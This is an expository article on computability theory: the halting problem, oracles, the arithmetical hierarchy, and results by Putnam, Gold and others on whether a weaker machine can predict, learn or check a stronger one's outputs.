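# Whether a weaker machine can predict, emulate or check a stronger one

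## Machines, oracles and levels of computational power

Computability theory is the branch of mathematical logic that studies which questions a machine can settle by following fixed rules, given all the time and memory it needs. It took shape in the 1930s, when Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene defined mechanical calculation precisely, and Turing and Church found well-posed questions that it cannot answer. Logicians have since studied imaginary machines that get outside help with such questions, and rank them by what they can compute with that help.

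The ranking gives a definite meaning to the question of what a weaker machine can get from a stronger one by watching it, questioning it or testing its claims, which would otherwise have none. One machine is stronger than another, in this sense, if it computes everything the other computes and something more. Speed does not affect the ranking, because a computer that runs a million times faster only finishes the same calculations sooner. Existing AI systems differ from one another only in speed and skill, so none is stronger than another in this sense.

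### Turing machines and the halting problem

Turing's model of calculation is deliberately crude. *Hypercomputation*, Ord's survey of machines more powerful than Turing's, describes it as a tape and a set of instructions. The tape is a row of squares, unlimited in one direction, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head reads and writes one square at a time. The machine has finitely many internal states, and each state has a few instructions of the form "if the head reads this symbol, replace it with that one, move one square left or right, and go to this other state". When no instruction applies, the machine halts, and whatever is on the tape is its output. For instance, a machine can tell even numbers from odd by moving along a number written as a row of 1s, erasing each 1 and switching between two states at each step. Its state when it reaches the end of the row shows whether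 the number is even or odd.

The list of states and instructions is the machine's *program*. A function is *computable* if some Turing machine halts with the right value on every input. Many programs fail this condition because they run forever on some inputs, and so compute only part of a function. Church's and Kleene's definitions do not involve a tape, but they pick out the same functions. This agreement is one reason most logicians accept the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a Turing machine can compute whatever a patient mathematician could compute with pencil, unlimited paper and no insight.

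Programs are finite strings of characters, so a machine can list and number them all. A program can then take another program's number, or its own, as input. But no machine can list exactly those programs that halt on every input, as Franklin and Porter (2020) note in *Key developments in algorithmic randomness*.

The *halting problem* asks, for any given program and input, whether the program ever halts on that input. No Turing machine answers it in every case. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual proof in a few lines:

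1. Suppose that some program H always gives the right answer.
2. Build a program q that takes a program p as input and uses H to find out whether p halts when its input is p itself.
3. If H's answer is yes, q goes into an endless loop. If the answer is no, q halts.
4. Now run q on q. It halts if and only if it does not halt, so H cannot exist.

Logicians call this a *diagonal argument*. In a table that lists every program down the side and again along the top as input, q behaves differently from each program p at the square where row p meets column p. These squares form the table's diagonal, and because q differs from every row somewhere along it, q has no row of its own. Turing's machines of 1936 were designed to run forever, and the word "halt" does not occur in his paper. Hamkins and Nenu trace the familiar self-referential argument to Kleene's 1952 textbook and the name "halting problem"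 to Martin Davis's 1958 textbook, though they think it fair to give Turing qualified credit.

The easy half of the halting problem is confirming that a program halts, which only requires running it and waiting. We can also detect a program stuck in a repeating loop, because its whole configuration eventually recurs. The hard cases are programs that keep running without repeating a configuration. Hamkins and Nenu's example is a program that searches for twin primes (pairs such as 11 and 13) and prints a digit for each new pair. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many pairs. If there are only finitely many, the program will eventually print its last digit and keep searching forever, but its behaviour won't show that this digit was the last.

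The theorem concerns the infinite family of halting questions as a whole. For any single question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, even if nobody knows which. So "a Turing machine cannot answer this" always means that no single program gets every case right.

### Oracles

In his doctoral dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, Turing (1938) imagined a machine with access to answers that no machine could produce. He called the source of these answers an oracle and said about its nature only that "it cannot be a machine". In modern terms, an *oracle* is a device that correctly answers whether any given number belongs to a fixed set A. In Ord's account, the machine marks out a number on its tape and enters a special calling state. It then moves to one of two other states, depending on whether the number is in A. Otherwise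 it works like an ordinary Turing machine, and a computation that halts has consulted the oracle only finitely many times.

A set B is *computable with the help of A* if some program with access to an oracle for A always halts and correctly determines whether a given number is in B. An oracle is often useful for questions that look different from the ones it answers. For example, Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A program can test 4, 6, 8 and so on, and halt at the first number that fails. An oracle for the halting problem would settle the conjecture by answering whether this program halts. Running the program without the oracle could refute the conjecture but never confirm it.

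A program with access to an oracle A for the halting problem still cannot decide which programs with access to A halt. The proof is the same four-step diagonal argument, with "program" replaced throughout by "program with access to A". If some such program H could decide this, then q, which also has access to A, would halt on itself if and only if it did not. The replacement works because the argument assumes only that programs can take one another as input and run one another as parts. Turing repeated his 1936 argument for oracle machines, and *Infinite Time Turing Machines* notes that most arguments in computability theory still hold when a fixed oracle is added.

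Every oracle A therefore has a halting problem that machines with access to A cannot solve. Logicians call this problem the *jump* of A and write it A′. A machine with an oracle for A′ can also answer every question about A, so A′ is strictly stronger than A. Repeating the jump, starting with no oracle, gives an endless sequence of stronger oracles: the ordinary halting problem, the halting problem for machines that have an oracle for the ordinary one, and so on.

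No oracle is the most powerful, even above all the finite levels. One can combine the finite levels into a single set, and *Effectivizing Lusin's Theorem* (2019) explains that no finite level computes this set, because it would then compute the level just above itself. But the set is itself an oracle, and its jump is more powerful still. Ord reaches the same conclusion by counting. Every function is computable with some oracle, since the oracle can be a table of the function's values. But each oracle makes only countably many functions computable, at most one per program, and there are uncountably many functions.

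The same argument works at every level, so many results that compare a Turing machine to a halting oracle also hold when comparing a machine that has a halting oracle to an oracle one level higher. The worked examples can therefore mostly use the bottom two levels.

### The arithmetical hierarchy

The *arithmetical hierarchy* is another way to measure how hard a question is, based only on the question's logical form. It starts with properties that a Turing machine can test, such as "program p has halted by step s", and classifies sets of numbers by how many alternating blocks of the quantifiers "there is" and "for all" must precede such a property to define the set. Names beginning with Σ (sigma) are for definitions that start with "there is", and names beginning with Π (pi) are for those that start with "for all".

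| Class | Form of the question | Example | What running programs can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | there is an x that passes the test | this program halts | confirm a yes |
| Π1 | every x passes the test | this search for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture never ends | expose a no |
| Σ2 | there is an x such that every y passes the test | this program prints only finitely many digits | neither, in general |
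| Π2 | for every x there is a y that passes the test | this program halts on every input | neither, in general |

The hierarchy classifies sets, but the Goldbach entry is a single statement. The relevant Π1 set is the set of all programs that never halt, and the conjecture is equivalent to the claim that one particular program belongs to it.

The step from the first level to the second is larger than it looks, because no finite amount of running can settle whether a program halts on every input. A program that has halted on a million inputs might still run forever on the next, and one that has been running on some input for a year might halt tomorrow. Turing's 1936 paper centred on a problem of this kind, whether a program prints infinitely many digits. Hamkins and Nenu show that this problem is as hard as any Π2 problem and strictly harder than the halting problem. Turing's 1938 oracle also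 answered questions of the form "for each x there is a y". It was two levels up the hierarchy of jumps, one above the halting oracle.

The two rankings match, a result known as *Post's theorem* after the logician Emil Post. Adding one more quantifier to a question corresponds to exactly one more jump of the oracle. The Σ1 sets are those whose members a plain Turing machine can confirm, the Σ2 sets are those whose members a machine with a halting oracle can confirm, and so on.

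Suppose a machine with a halting oracle has to confirm that a program p prints only finitely many digits. For each number m in turn, it asks the oracle whether a program that runs p until it has printed m digits, and then stops, would halt. If p prints only seven digits, the answer is no at m = 8, which confirms that the output is finite. If p prints forever, every answer is yes and the questions never end. This method can therefore confirm that the output is finite but not that it is infinite, just as a plain Turing machine, one level down, can confirm that a program halts by running it but cannot in general confirm that it never halts.

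Logicians use Δ (delta) for sets that have both a "there is" definition and a "for all" definition at the same level. At the first level, these are the computable sets. If one search always finds a witness when the answer is yes, and another always finds one when the answer is no, a machine can run both side by side until one finishes. At the second level, by a general rule that Franklin and Porter state, the Δ2 sets are those computable with the help of the halting problem. They are also the *limit computable* sets, for which a plain Turing machine can settle on the right answer after revising its answer finitely many times.

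The hierarchy never collapses. If its bottom level did, Hamkins and Nenu explain, a machine could decide every "there is" statement, and therefore its negation. The machine could then put another quantifier in front and decide the result. By repeating this step, it could decide statements at every level of the hierarchy unaided.

### Incomparable oracles and high oracles

Most oracles do not fit on a single ladder of computational power. Franklin and Porter describe an uncountable family of sets for which every function a machine can compute using the set eventually stays below some computable function. The non-computable sets in this family cannot be used to solve the halting problem, and an oracle for the halting problem cannot compute them. Some pairs of machines therefore cannot be ranked by strength, because each can compute something that no Turing machine can, yet neither can do everything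 the other does.

Rate of growth also identifies the oracles that matter most for prediction. An oracle A is *high* if the halting problem for machines with oracle A is at least as hard as the halting problem for machines with an ordinary halting oracle. Donald Martin found an equivalent definition that is easier to work with. A is high exactly when some function f, computable from A, *dominates* every computable function, meaning that for each computable function g, f(n) is at least as large as g(n) for all sufficiently large n.

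The halting oracle is high, and the function f is easy to build. Given n, a machine with the oracle uses it to find which of the programs numbered 0 to n halt on input n, runs those programs, and takes the largest output as f(n). If program 50 computes g, then f(n) is at least as large as g(n) for every n from 50 onwards. Some high oracles do not solve the halting problem.

A dominating function f provides a time limit. To guess whether program p halts on every input, which is a Π2 question, a machine with a high oracle can run p at stage n on the inputs 0 to n for f(n) steps each. It guesses yes if p has halted on all of them, and no otherwise. If p halts on every input, the time it needs is a computable function, so f eventually exceeds it and the guess settles on yes. If p runs forever on some input, the guess settles on no once n reaches that input. The machine therefore settles on the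 right answer for every program after finitely many errors, which no plain Turing machine can do.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Oracles measure what a machine can do with infinitely many questions. For finite strings of output, a more useful measure is *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the string. Franklin and Porter compare a string of 50,000 1s with a record of 50,000 tosses of a fair coin. A very short program can print the first, while almost any program for the coin tosses has to contain nearly the whole record.

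The exact figure depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a program of fixed length can translate one language into another. Most strings are incompressible. There are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n−10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can shrink by more than ten bits. Proving that a particular string is incompressible is harder. Ord notes that finding the shortest program for an arbitrary string is equivalent to solving the halting problem, because some shorter program may still be running, and nobody can be sure that it won't halt and print the string.

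A machine with a halting oracle can print sequences that are far more complex by this measure than any a Turing machine can print. If a Turing machine prints an endless sequence, its program and the number n are enough to describe the first n symbols, which takes about log₂ n bits plus a constant. A machine with a halting oracle can print the binary digits of Gregory Chaitin's number Ω, the probability that a program halts if coin tosses choose its bits. Without the oracle, no program much shorter than n bits can print the first n of those digits.

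### Whether any such machine exists

Nobody has built a halting oracle, and no known physical process works as one. AI theory uses these devices in thought experiments. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Hypercomputer*, calls it "exceptionally unlikely" that our universe contains one, but defends the idea as a way to make the question of which agents can model which others precise enough for theorems. In his example, agent Y has a strong oracle and a weak proof system, while agent X has a weak oracle and a strong proof system. Y can predict X directly, but X can only prove things about Y. The biographical article *Alan Turing* similarly treats the original oracle as a mathematical tool for studying relative computability, though it also mentions a reading in which the oracle represents a mathematician's intuition.

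Ord is less ready to dismiss the hardware. He argues that the failure of clever people to design a machine more powerful than Turing's is poor evidence that physics forbids one. One design he reviews takes one second for its first step, then half as long for each step as for the one before. It completes infinitely many steps in two seconds, so it could simulate any program and show by then whether the program ever halted. His complaint about the evidence is fair, but the design doesn't explain how steps could physically keep getting shorter without limit.

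He also imagines a mineral whose rods all have the same length, and supposes that the digits of this length form a sequence no Turing machine can compute. Measuring a rod would then be a process beyond any Turing machine. But the rod would be useless as an oracle unless someone could also find out which mathematical questions the digits answer. So someone could own a stronger device without being in a position to rely on it, and much of what follows concerns this problem.

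### What "predicting a stronger machine" can mean

People who ask whether a weaker machine can predict a stronger one may have any of several tasks in mind, and the answers differ.

| Task | What counts as success |
|---|---|
| Name every next output | Given the record so far, the predictor names the next output and is never wrong |
| Be right eventually | The weaker machine may revise its guess on each question finitely often, and its last guess is right |
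| Be right mostly | Errors make up a vanishing share of all the answers |
| Give probabilities | The weaker machine attaches odds to the next output, and the odds hold up against the record |
| Emulate | The weaker machine computes the same function as the stronger one, without further help from it |
| Check a claim | The weaker machine accepts the stronger one's true answers and rejects its false ones |
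| Certify in advance | From a machine's program alone, the weaker machine establishes how it will behave on every input |

A weaker machine can sometimes predict most of a stronger machine's output, and check part of it, without being able to compute all of it. Suppose a machine with a halting oracle prints an endless row of bits. At position 2^k it prints 1 if program number k halts when started on a blank tape, and 0 if it does not. It prints 0 at every other position. Only twenty powers of two are below a million, so a weaker machine that always guesses 0 is right on at least 999,980 of the first million positions. No Turing machine can compute the whole row, because that would solve the halting problem. But a Turing machine can eventually reach the right answer for each bit at position 2^k by guessing 0, running program k, and changing the guess to 1 if the program halts. The stronger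 machine can show that a 1 is correct by stating how many steps program k takes, which the weaker machine can check by running the program for that many steps. In general, it has no comparable way to show that a 0 at such a position is correct.

The tasks also differ in how the weaker machine gets its information. A predictor receives a fixed stream of outputs in an order it does not control. Ord describes a design by Jack Copeland and Richard Sylvan, the coupled Turing machine, that receives bits this way, one at a time as it computes. A machine with an oracle can instead select its queries, and each query can depend on earlier answers. If the stream lists the answers to all halting questions in order, this difference affects only how long the computation takes, because the machine can wait for the hundredth bit instead of asking the hundredth question.

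Most output streams reveal less about the machine that produces them. A machine with a halting oracle may print only zeros, or the digits of π, and a very simple program can then predict its output perfectly, however long it runs. Predicting this output does not show how the machine would answer a question about halting, and an observer would have to ask it one to find out.

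## Predicting every next output

The strictest kind of prediction allows no errors. Mathematicians usually study a slightly looser kind, because any predictor needs some data before it can pick up a pattern. This kind allows finitely many errors over an endless sequence, and nobody has to know when the last one has happened. Even then, a weaker machine can predict only sequences it could have printed itself.

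### Why exact prediction amounts to emulation

If a computable predictor makes only finitely many errors on a sequence, then the sequence is computable. To prove this, suppose that the last error is at position m, and write the following program:

1. Store the first m outputs in a table.
2. To get output m + 1, run the predictor on the table. Its answer is right, because the last error is already past.
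3. Add this answer to the record, run the predictor on the longer record to get output m + 2, and carry on in the same way.

The program prints the whole sequence without seeing any of it beyond position m. Belot's *Mechanical Turkeys* uses this construction in proving a theorem that Bārzdiņš published in 1972.

The row of bits from the previous section has a 1 at position 2^k if program number k halts and a 0 everywhere else. A predictor that always guesses 0 is rarely wrong, but it errs infinitely often because infinitely many programs halt. If any computable predictor made its last error at position n, a program could print the entire row by storing the first n bits in a table and using the predictor for the rest. No Turing machine can print this row, so every computable predictor errs infinitely often on it.

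Conversely, given a program for a sequence, a predictor can count the outputs so far, run the program for one more, and predict the result. Legg (2018), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, notes that such a predictor is longer than the program by only a fixed number of bits. So for a single stream of outputs, exact prediction and emulation are the same ability, though this doesn't extend to whatever else the machine can compute.

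The proof shows that the emulating program exists but does not identify it, because the weaker machine can never determine m. Even after a billion correct predictions, the next one may be wrong. The outputs seen so far can't establish that the stream is uncomputable either, since every finite string of bits is the beginning of some computable sequence. On an uncomputable stream, the predictor never stops making errors, but it can never rule out that the latest error was its last.

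All of this still holds if the predictor has an oracle. If it consults an oracle A and makes only finitely many errors, the same three steps compute the sequence with the help of A. A machine with a halting oracle therefore cannot predict a list of answers to the halting problem for machines with a halting oracle. Similarly, a machine with a high oracle that does not solve the ordinary halting problem will keep making errors on a list of answers to that problem.

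### Putnam's always-wrong sequence

The theorem leaves open whether a single computable predictor could handle every computable sequence, but Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that none can. For any computable predictor that always gives an answer, we can construct a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of what the predictor guesses from the bits before it, starting with its guess from an empty record. This sequence is computable, and the predictor gets every bit wrong.

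For example, suppose the predictor guesses whichever bit has been more common so far, and guesses 0 if there is a tie. It starts with a tie and guesses 0, so the first bit of the sequence is the opposite, 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, which restores the tie. The sequence continues in the simple pattern 101010…. We could repair the predictor by making it check for alternating bits first, but the repaired predictor is a new program, and Putnam's construction gives a new sequence that it predicts wrongly. Anyone with a copy of the predictor's program can work out the whole sequence beforehand, so the sequence doesn't have to react to the predictor while it runs.

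Putnam was arguing against Rudolf Carnap's programme of inductive logic. Sterkenburg (2018), in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, explains that Putnam took the programme's aim to be specifying a universal learning machine. Ray Solomonoff's later theory describes a predictor that learns every computable sequence, but this predictor is uncomputable. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, treats the theory as an attempt to meet two computability requirements for a universal predictor, and uses a generalised form of Putnam's argument to show that the attempt fails. Legg points out that random guessing does not avoid the problem, because a program can estimate how likely the predictor is to guess each bit and print the less likely one.

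Even if a predictor is allowed to run forever without answering, there is some computable sequence on which it gives no answer or a wrong one infinitely often. Putnam's construction does not prove this, because it gets stuck when the predictor gives no answer, but Belot's proof does. Suppose a predictor failed only finitely often on each computable sequence. Whatever string has been printed so far, the predictor must then answer on some continuation of it, because the string is the beginning of a computable sequence. A program can try all continuations in parallel until the predictor answers on one, print that continuation, and add the opposite of the predictor's answer. By repeating this, the program prints a computable sequence on which the predictor is wrong infinitely often, which contradicts the assumption.

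Allowing a predictor to sometimes give no answer does help with smaller classes of sequences. Belot's example is the class of *self-describing* sequences. Each begins with some number k of 0s followed by a 1, and program number k computes the whole sequence. A predictor can guess 0 until the first 1 arrives, count the 0s before it, and then run program k to get each later answer. It makes exactly one error on every self-describing sequence. If a sequence only looks self-describing, program k may never halt, and then the predictor never answers. No predictor that always answers can learn this whole class.

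### Gold's theorem on identifying programs

A machine could also watch the outputs and try to guess the program that produces them. In the standard form of this task, which E. Mark Gold set out in 1967, the learner sees more and more values of a computable function and guesses a program after each one. It *identifies the function in the limit* if its guesses eventually settle on one program that computes the function. *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* (Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difficulty with a string of thirty bits that starts 110010010000111111. The string fits the binary expansion of π, but it also fits the fraction 47627751/15160384, so a learner that guesses π may have to change its guess when it sees more bits.

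Gold proved that no computable learner identifies every computable function. This follows from the theorem above about predictors that may give no prediction. If a computable learner could identify every computable function, we could predict each next output by running the learner's latest guess. Some early guesses might run forever, but once the learner settled on a correct program, every prediction would be right. This predictor would work for every computable sequence, which the earlier theorem rules out.

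According to Bienvenu and colleagues, the main obstacle is programs that print a few outputs and then print nothing more, because no algorithm can separate these from programs that keep printing forever. *Extremes in the Degrees of Inferability*, by Fortnow, Gasarch and colleagues, illustrates the problem with two classes of functions. In the first, each function's value at 17 is the number of a program that computes the function. In the second, each function is 0 from some point on. A learner can identify every function in the first class by reading the value at 17, and every function in the second by guessing that the zeros will continue, but no learner can identify every function in both. After a long run of zeros, a learner has to decide whether to trust the program whose number appeared at 17, and that program may be running on an input where it will never halt.

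### Majority vote over a list of candidates

Prediction is easy when we can list the candidate programs and know that they all halt. Suppose that one of 1,024 always-halting programs produces the stream. At each step, the predictor runs every remaining candidate and predicts the most common output. Whenever that prediction is wrong, it discards every candidate whose output was wrong. Each error removes at least half of the remaining candidates, but never the true program. After ten errors only the true program can remain, so the predictor makes at most ten errors, however long the stream runs.

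A simpler method, *learning by enumeration*, always follows the first candidate on the list that still fits the record. It can make up to 1,023 errors here, but it also works for an infinite list. If the true program is in place k, the predictor makes at most k − 1 errors, because each error eliminates an earlier candidate. Voting also works for infinite lists if earlier candidates get more weight. With a weight of 1/(k(k + 1)) for candidate k, the weights add up to 1 and each error removes about half of the remaining weight, so the predictor makes roughly 20 errors on a stream from candidate 1,000, instead of as many as 999.

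Such a list has to come from a single program that, given any k and n, halts with output n of candidate k. By Belot's version of Bārzdiņš's theorem, a predictor that always answers can learn a class of sequences if and only if some list of this kind contains the whole class. The proof builds a list from the predictor by taking each finite string in turn and having the predictor continue it with its own predictions. Any sequence that the predictor eventually gets right is on this list, because it consists of a finite string up to the last error, followed by the predictor's own predictions.

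No such list contains every computable sequence, by another diagonal argument. A program can print the opposite of bit k of sequence k for every k, and the result differs from every sequence on the list. Listing all Turing machine programs instead would not work, because some never halt and a vote that included them would never finish.

Time limits are the usual way to get a usable list. If we pair every program with every polynomial time limit and output 0 when time runs out, every candidate halts. Taking a similar approach, Papazov and Flammarion (2025) prove in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit* that a learner can identify all functions computable in polynomial time from inputs and outputs alone. Legg describes one short predictor that learns every sequence whose first n bits take fewer than 2^n steps to compute, for all large n. So the computable sequences that cause trouble take enormously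 long to compute.

Legg's predictor needs a lot of time to do this. To predict bit n + 1, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, which already comes to about four trillion steps when n is 20. Putnam's construction also works against predictors with a time limit, because a machine can print a sequence that a given predictor always gets wrong by running the predictor and flipping each answer. This takes hardly more time per bit than the predictor needs, so a faster machine can do it to a slower one even when they differ only in speed.

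### How complex a predictor has to be

Simple predictors can learn some very complex sequences. The rule "always guess 0" learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros, because all its errors fall among the first million bits. But Legg finds that a predictor that learns *every* sequence of Kolmogorov complexity at most n bits must itself have a complexity of about n bits.

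His lower bound follows from Putnam's construction, which gives, for any predictor p, a sequence that p always predicts wrongly. A program for that sequence consists of p plus a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most a constant more complex than p. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, so p must have complexity of at least n minus a constant.

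For the upper bound, Legg builds a predictor that contains a number h, the count of programs of up to n bits that print forever. At each step, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have produced enough output, then predicts the next output of one that matches the record. The wait always ends because h programs print forever. Writing h down takes about n bits, and the rest of the predictor takes about 2 log₂ n more.

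Nearly all of this length is needed to ensure that the predictor always answers. A predictor that need not answer on sequences outside the class has to contain only the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits. It can run all programs of up to n bits, discard each one it finds to contradict the record, and output the first answer from any remaining program. On a sequence in the class, the correct program eventually answers, and each wrong program can cause only finitely many wrong predictions before the predictor discards it. A similar method identifies programs. Kaufmann and Stephan, in *Robust Learning with Infinite Additional Information*, report a theorem of Freivalds and Wiehagen that a learner can identify any computable function if it also receives an upper bound on the size of some program for that function.

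Legg also proves that in any consistent formal system, once n is large enough, no proof can show that a particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to n. Otherwise, a short program could search through all proofs and print the first predictor proved to do this. That predictor could be described in only about log₂ n bits, but any predictor that learns all those sequences needs n bits. Legg estimates that for reasonable formal systems the limit is around n = 1,000. Predictors exist beyond this limit, and someone might own one without being able to prove what it can do.

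### What it costs to learn every computable function

A learner with a halting oracle can do what computable learners cannot, and Gold gave a procedure for it. After each new value, the learner names the lowest-numbered program that halts on every input seen so far and gives the observed values. The oracle lets it check that a program halts before running it, so it never gets stuck waiting for one that doesn't. Each program numbered below the first correct one fails to halt or gives a wrong value on some input, so the learner eventually rules them all out and settles on the correct one.

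This is more help than the learner needs. Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum proved in 1991 that an oracle lets a learner identify every computable function exactly when the oracle is high. One direction of the proof again uses f, the dominating function that a high oracle computes, as a time limit. In Kaufmann and Stephan's version, the learner takes n values and runs each of the first n programs for f(n) steps. It then names the first program that reproduces all the values in time. Once n is large enough, the correct program finishes in time, so the learner can ignore any program that misses the deadline without finding out whether it would ever halt.

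Predicting every computable function also requires a high oracle. Kaufmann and Stephan show this by using the predictor to build a fast-growing function. As in the proof about lists, they extend every finite string with the predictor's own predictions and number the resulting functions. At each x, they add up the values of functions 0 to x. Every computable function is among these continuations, so the sum is eventually at least as large as any computable function. Any oracle that computes such a dominating function is high.

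That argument relies on outputs that can be arbitrarily large. It fails for sequences of bits, because the sum never exceeds x + 1, and weaker oracles can in fact be enough for prediction. Jockusch (1972), in *Degrees in Which the Recursive Sets Are Uniformly Recursive*, determined which oracles can produce a list that contains every computable bit sequence, possibly along with others. These are the high oracles and those that compute a complete extension of Peano arithmetic, meaning a consistent theory that contains the usual axioms for whole numbers and settles every arithmetical statement. By the proof about lists, they are also exactly the oracles that allow a machine to predict every computable bit sequence with finitely many errors on each.

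Jockusch showed that some oracles in the second group are *low*, which means that their own halting problem is no harder than the ordinary one. These oracles cannot solve the ordinary halting problem, but they can still supply a usable list by filling gaps. Where program k halts on input n with a 0 or a 1, the list has that bit, and where the program never halts, the list has a filler bit. The machine cannot distinguish real answers from filler, but this doesn't matter for prediction, because every computable bit sequence has a program that leaves no gaps, so the sequence appears on the list intact.

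Kaufmann and Stephan note that identifying a program for every computable bit sequence still requires a high oracle. A machine with a low oracle of Jockusch's kind will eventually predict each of these sequences perfectly, but it cannot settle on an ordinary program that prints the sequence in every case. This is consistent with the theorem that exact prediction amounts to emulation, because the theorem yields a program that consults the oracle, and turning it into one that works without the oracle is a further task.

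Fortnow and colleagues prove that no fixed number of questions to an oracle is enough to learn every computable function, whatever the oracle. If m questions were enough, we could replace the oracle with 2^m computable learners, one for each possible pattern of answers, but no finite team of computable learners can cover all computable functions. With a halting oracle, a learner has to keep asking questions forever on some functions. An oracle that answers whether a program halts on every input lets the learner stop asking after finitely many questions, because the learner can check each candidate program once before considering it.

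Learning can be harder when the learner sees only the members of a set, in some order, and is never told which numbers are missing from it. Terwijn (2002), in *Learning and Computing in the Limit*, reports that a universal learner for this task requires an oracle at least two jumps up, which is a stronger requirement than being high.

When the data are random, the learner has to find a probability distribution instead of a function. Bienvenu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this in general. An algorithm can estimate a coin's unknown bias ever more closely from the tosses, but even when the bias is a computable number, no algorithm settles on a program for its exact value in every case. *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit* (Barmpalias and Stephan, 2017) shows that the oracles that make it possible to learn all computable distributions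 are again exactly the high ones.

### Watching the computation as well as the output

Gold's learner sees only inputs and outputs. Papazov and Flammarion ask what changes if the learner also sees some of the steps in between, like a student watching a teacher solve a problem on a blackboard.

In Papazov and Flammarion's first setting, each example comes with an upper bound, correct up to a constant factor, on the number of steps the computation took. With these bounds, a learner can identify every function that a Turing machine computes, even functions that are undefined on some inputs. The learner can go through all pairs of a program and a constant c, run the program on each observed input for c times the stated bound, and discard the pair if the right output has not appeared by then. Every test ends, and some pair passes them all. The time bounds limit how long the learner runs each program,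 as the dominating function did for a learner with a high oracle. To extend the result to other physical computers, Papazov and Flammarion assume that a Turing machine can simulate them with limited loss of speed, which is widely believed but unproven.

In Papazov and Flammarion's second setting, the learner sees a trace of the computation. For a Turing machine, the trace shows what the head reads and writes and where it moves, but not the machine's internal states. The learner only has to discover the finite table that determines the next action from the current state and symbol. They reduce this to the much older problem of inferring a *finite-state transducer*, a device with finitely many states that turns each incoming symbol into an outgoing one.

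Neither kind of observation puts an upper limit on how much data the learner needs. Papazov and Flammarion study *characteristic sets*, collections of examples that, once seen, fix the learner's guess on the right function. They prove that even with full traces, and even for functions computable in linear time, no algorithm can in general compute such a set, and no polynomial bounds its total size. The learner will eventually reach the right program, but a teacher cannot in general calculate which examples would get it there.

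These results also assume that the observed machine does not use an oracle. If it does, a trace that includes the queries and answers can still reveal the machine's finite table of instructions. The observer can then predict the machine's next query, but without the oracle it has no general way to compute the answer.

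## Being right eventually, or on most inputs

Exact prediction allows finitely many errors over a stream, and a Turing machine can achieve this only for streams that a Turing machine could print. Without an oracle, it can do much more under two looser standards. The first lets the machine revise its answer to each question finitely many times, as long as the last answer is right. The second allows only one answer per question but accepts errors on a small share of the questions.

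### Answering by trial and error

A Turing machine can eventually get every halting question right, using the method that worked for the row of halting answers. It first answers "never halts", then runs the program and changes its answer if the program halts. It changes its answer at most once per program and always ends on the right one.

Two papers in the same volume of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* made this a general notion. Gold's *Limiting recursion* (1965) studies algorithms that produce an endless sequence of guesses for each problem. Such an algorithm solves a problem *in the limit* if, from some point on, its guesses are all correct and the same. Putnam's *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski* (1965) starts from ordinary decision procedures, but lets the machine change its answer any finite number of times and doesn't require a way to tell whether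 it has finished.

Some questions require a machine to change its guess more than once. To find a shortest program that prints a given string of 1,000 bits, a machine can start with a program that contains the string. It then runs all shorter programs side by side and switches whenever one that is shorter than its current guess prints the string. Each switch shortens the guess by at least one bit, so there are at most about a thousand switches, and the last guess is a shortest program. Schubert (1974), in *Iterated Limiting Recursion and the Program Minimization Problem*, proved a general version of this for any finite list of inputs and outputs.

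Putnam also asked which sets a machine can eventually get right if it changes its answer at most k times on every input, for some fixed k. He found that they are exactly the sets we can build from finitely many Σ1 sets with "and", "or" and "not". For example, a machine needs at most two changes to get "exactly one of the programs p and q halts" right. It starts with "no", changes to "yes" when one of them halts, and changes back to "no" if the other halts too.

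No fixed k is enough to decide whether an odd number of the programs on a given list halt. Anyone who knows the procedure can write a list of ten programs that each run the procedure on that same list. The programs take turns, and each waits until the procedure's answer is right for the programs that have halted so far, then halts and makes it wrong. The procedure has to change its answer at least ten times before it ends on the right one.

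### The limit lemma

Trial and error can decide exactly the sets that a machine with a halting oracle can decide. Logicians call this the *limit lemma*, and *On the arithmetical complexity of models* (2025) credits it to Joseph Shoenfield. Gold and Putnam each proved it in 1965, by showing that the sets with a trial-and-error procedure are exactly the Δ2 sets.

To prove one direction, suppose a set has a trial-and-error procedure. A machine with a halting oracle can find the procedure's last answer to any question. After each stage, it writes a program that runs the later stages and halts if the answer changes, then asks the oracle whether that program ever halts. If it never does, the current answer is final.

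For the other direction, suppose that a machine M computes the set with a halting oracle. A plain Turing machine can simulate M in rounds. In round s it runs M for s steps. Whenever M queries the oracle about a program, the Turing machine runs that program for s steps and replies "halts" if it has halted by then and "never halts" otherwise. If M finishes, its output becomes the current answer. With a true oracle, M would make only finitely many queries. After enough rounds, every program in those queries that ever halts has done so, and from then on M gets correct replies and gives the right output.

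The imitation can go wrong many times before it succeeds, because a false answer to one question can lead M to ask different questions later. If M always asks three questions, the output can change up to seven times. The third answer may change from "never halts" to "halts", then the second answer may change and lead to a new third question, and so on. With k questions, the output can change up to 2^k − 1 times.

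### Why nobody can tell which change is the last

A machine with a halting oracle halts when it has its answer, but the weaker machine imitating it never halts. Putnam notes that even after the procedure has reached the correct answer, "we are never sure that we have the correct answer". In *Limiting recursion and the arithmetic hierarchy*, Criscuolo, Minicozzi and Trautteur (1975) contrast this with an ordinary search, which signals success by halting.

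For any procedure that eventually settles on the right answer to every question about an uncomputable set, no program can calculate, for each question, a stage after which the answer no longer changes. If one could, we could run the procedure up to that stage and read off the right answer, so the set would be computable. In the case of halting, this means that no computable function of n is always at least as large as the longest running time among the halting programs numbered 0 to n.

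Some answers are still recognisably final, such as "this program halts". If a procedure never changes its answer more than k times, its answer is also final after the kth change.

### Questions that need repeated limits

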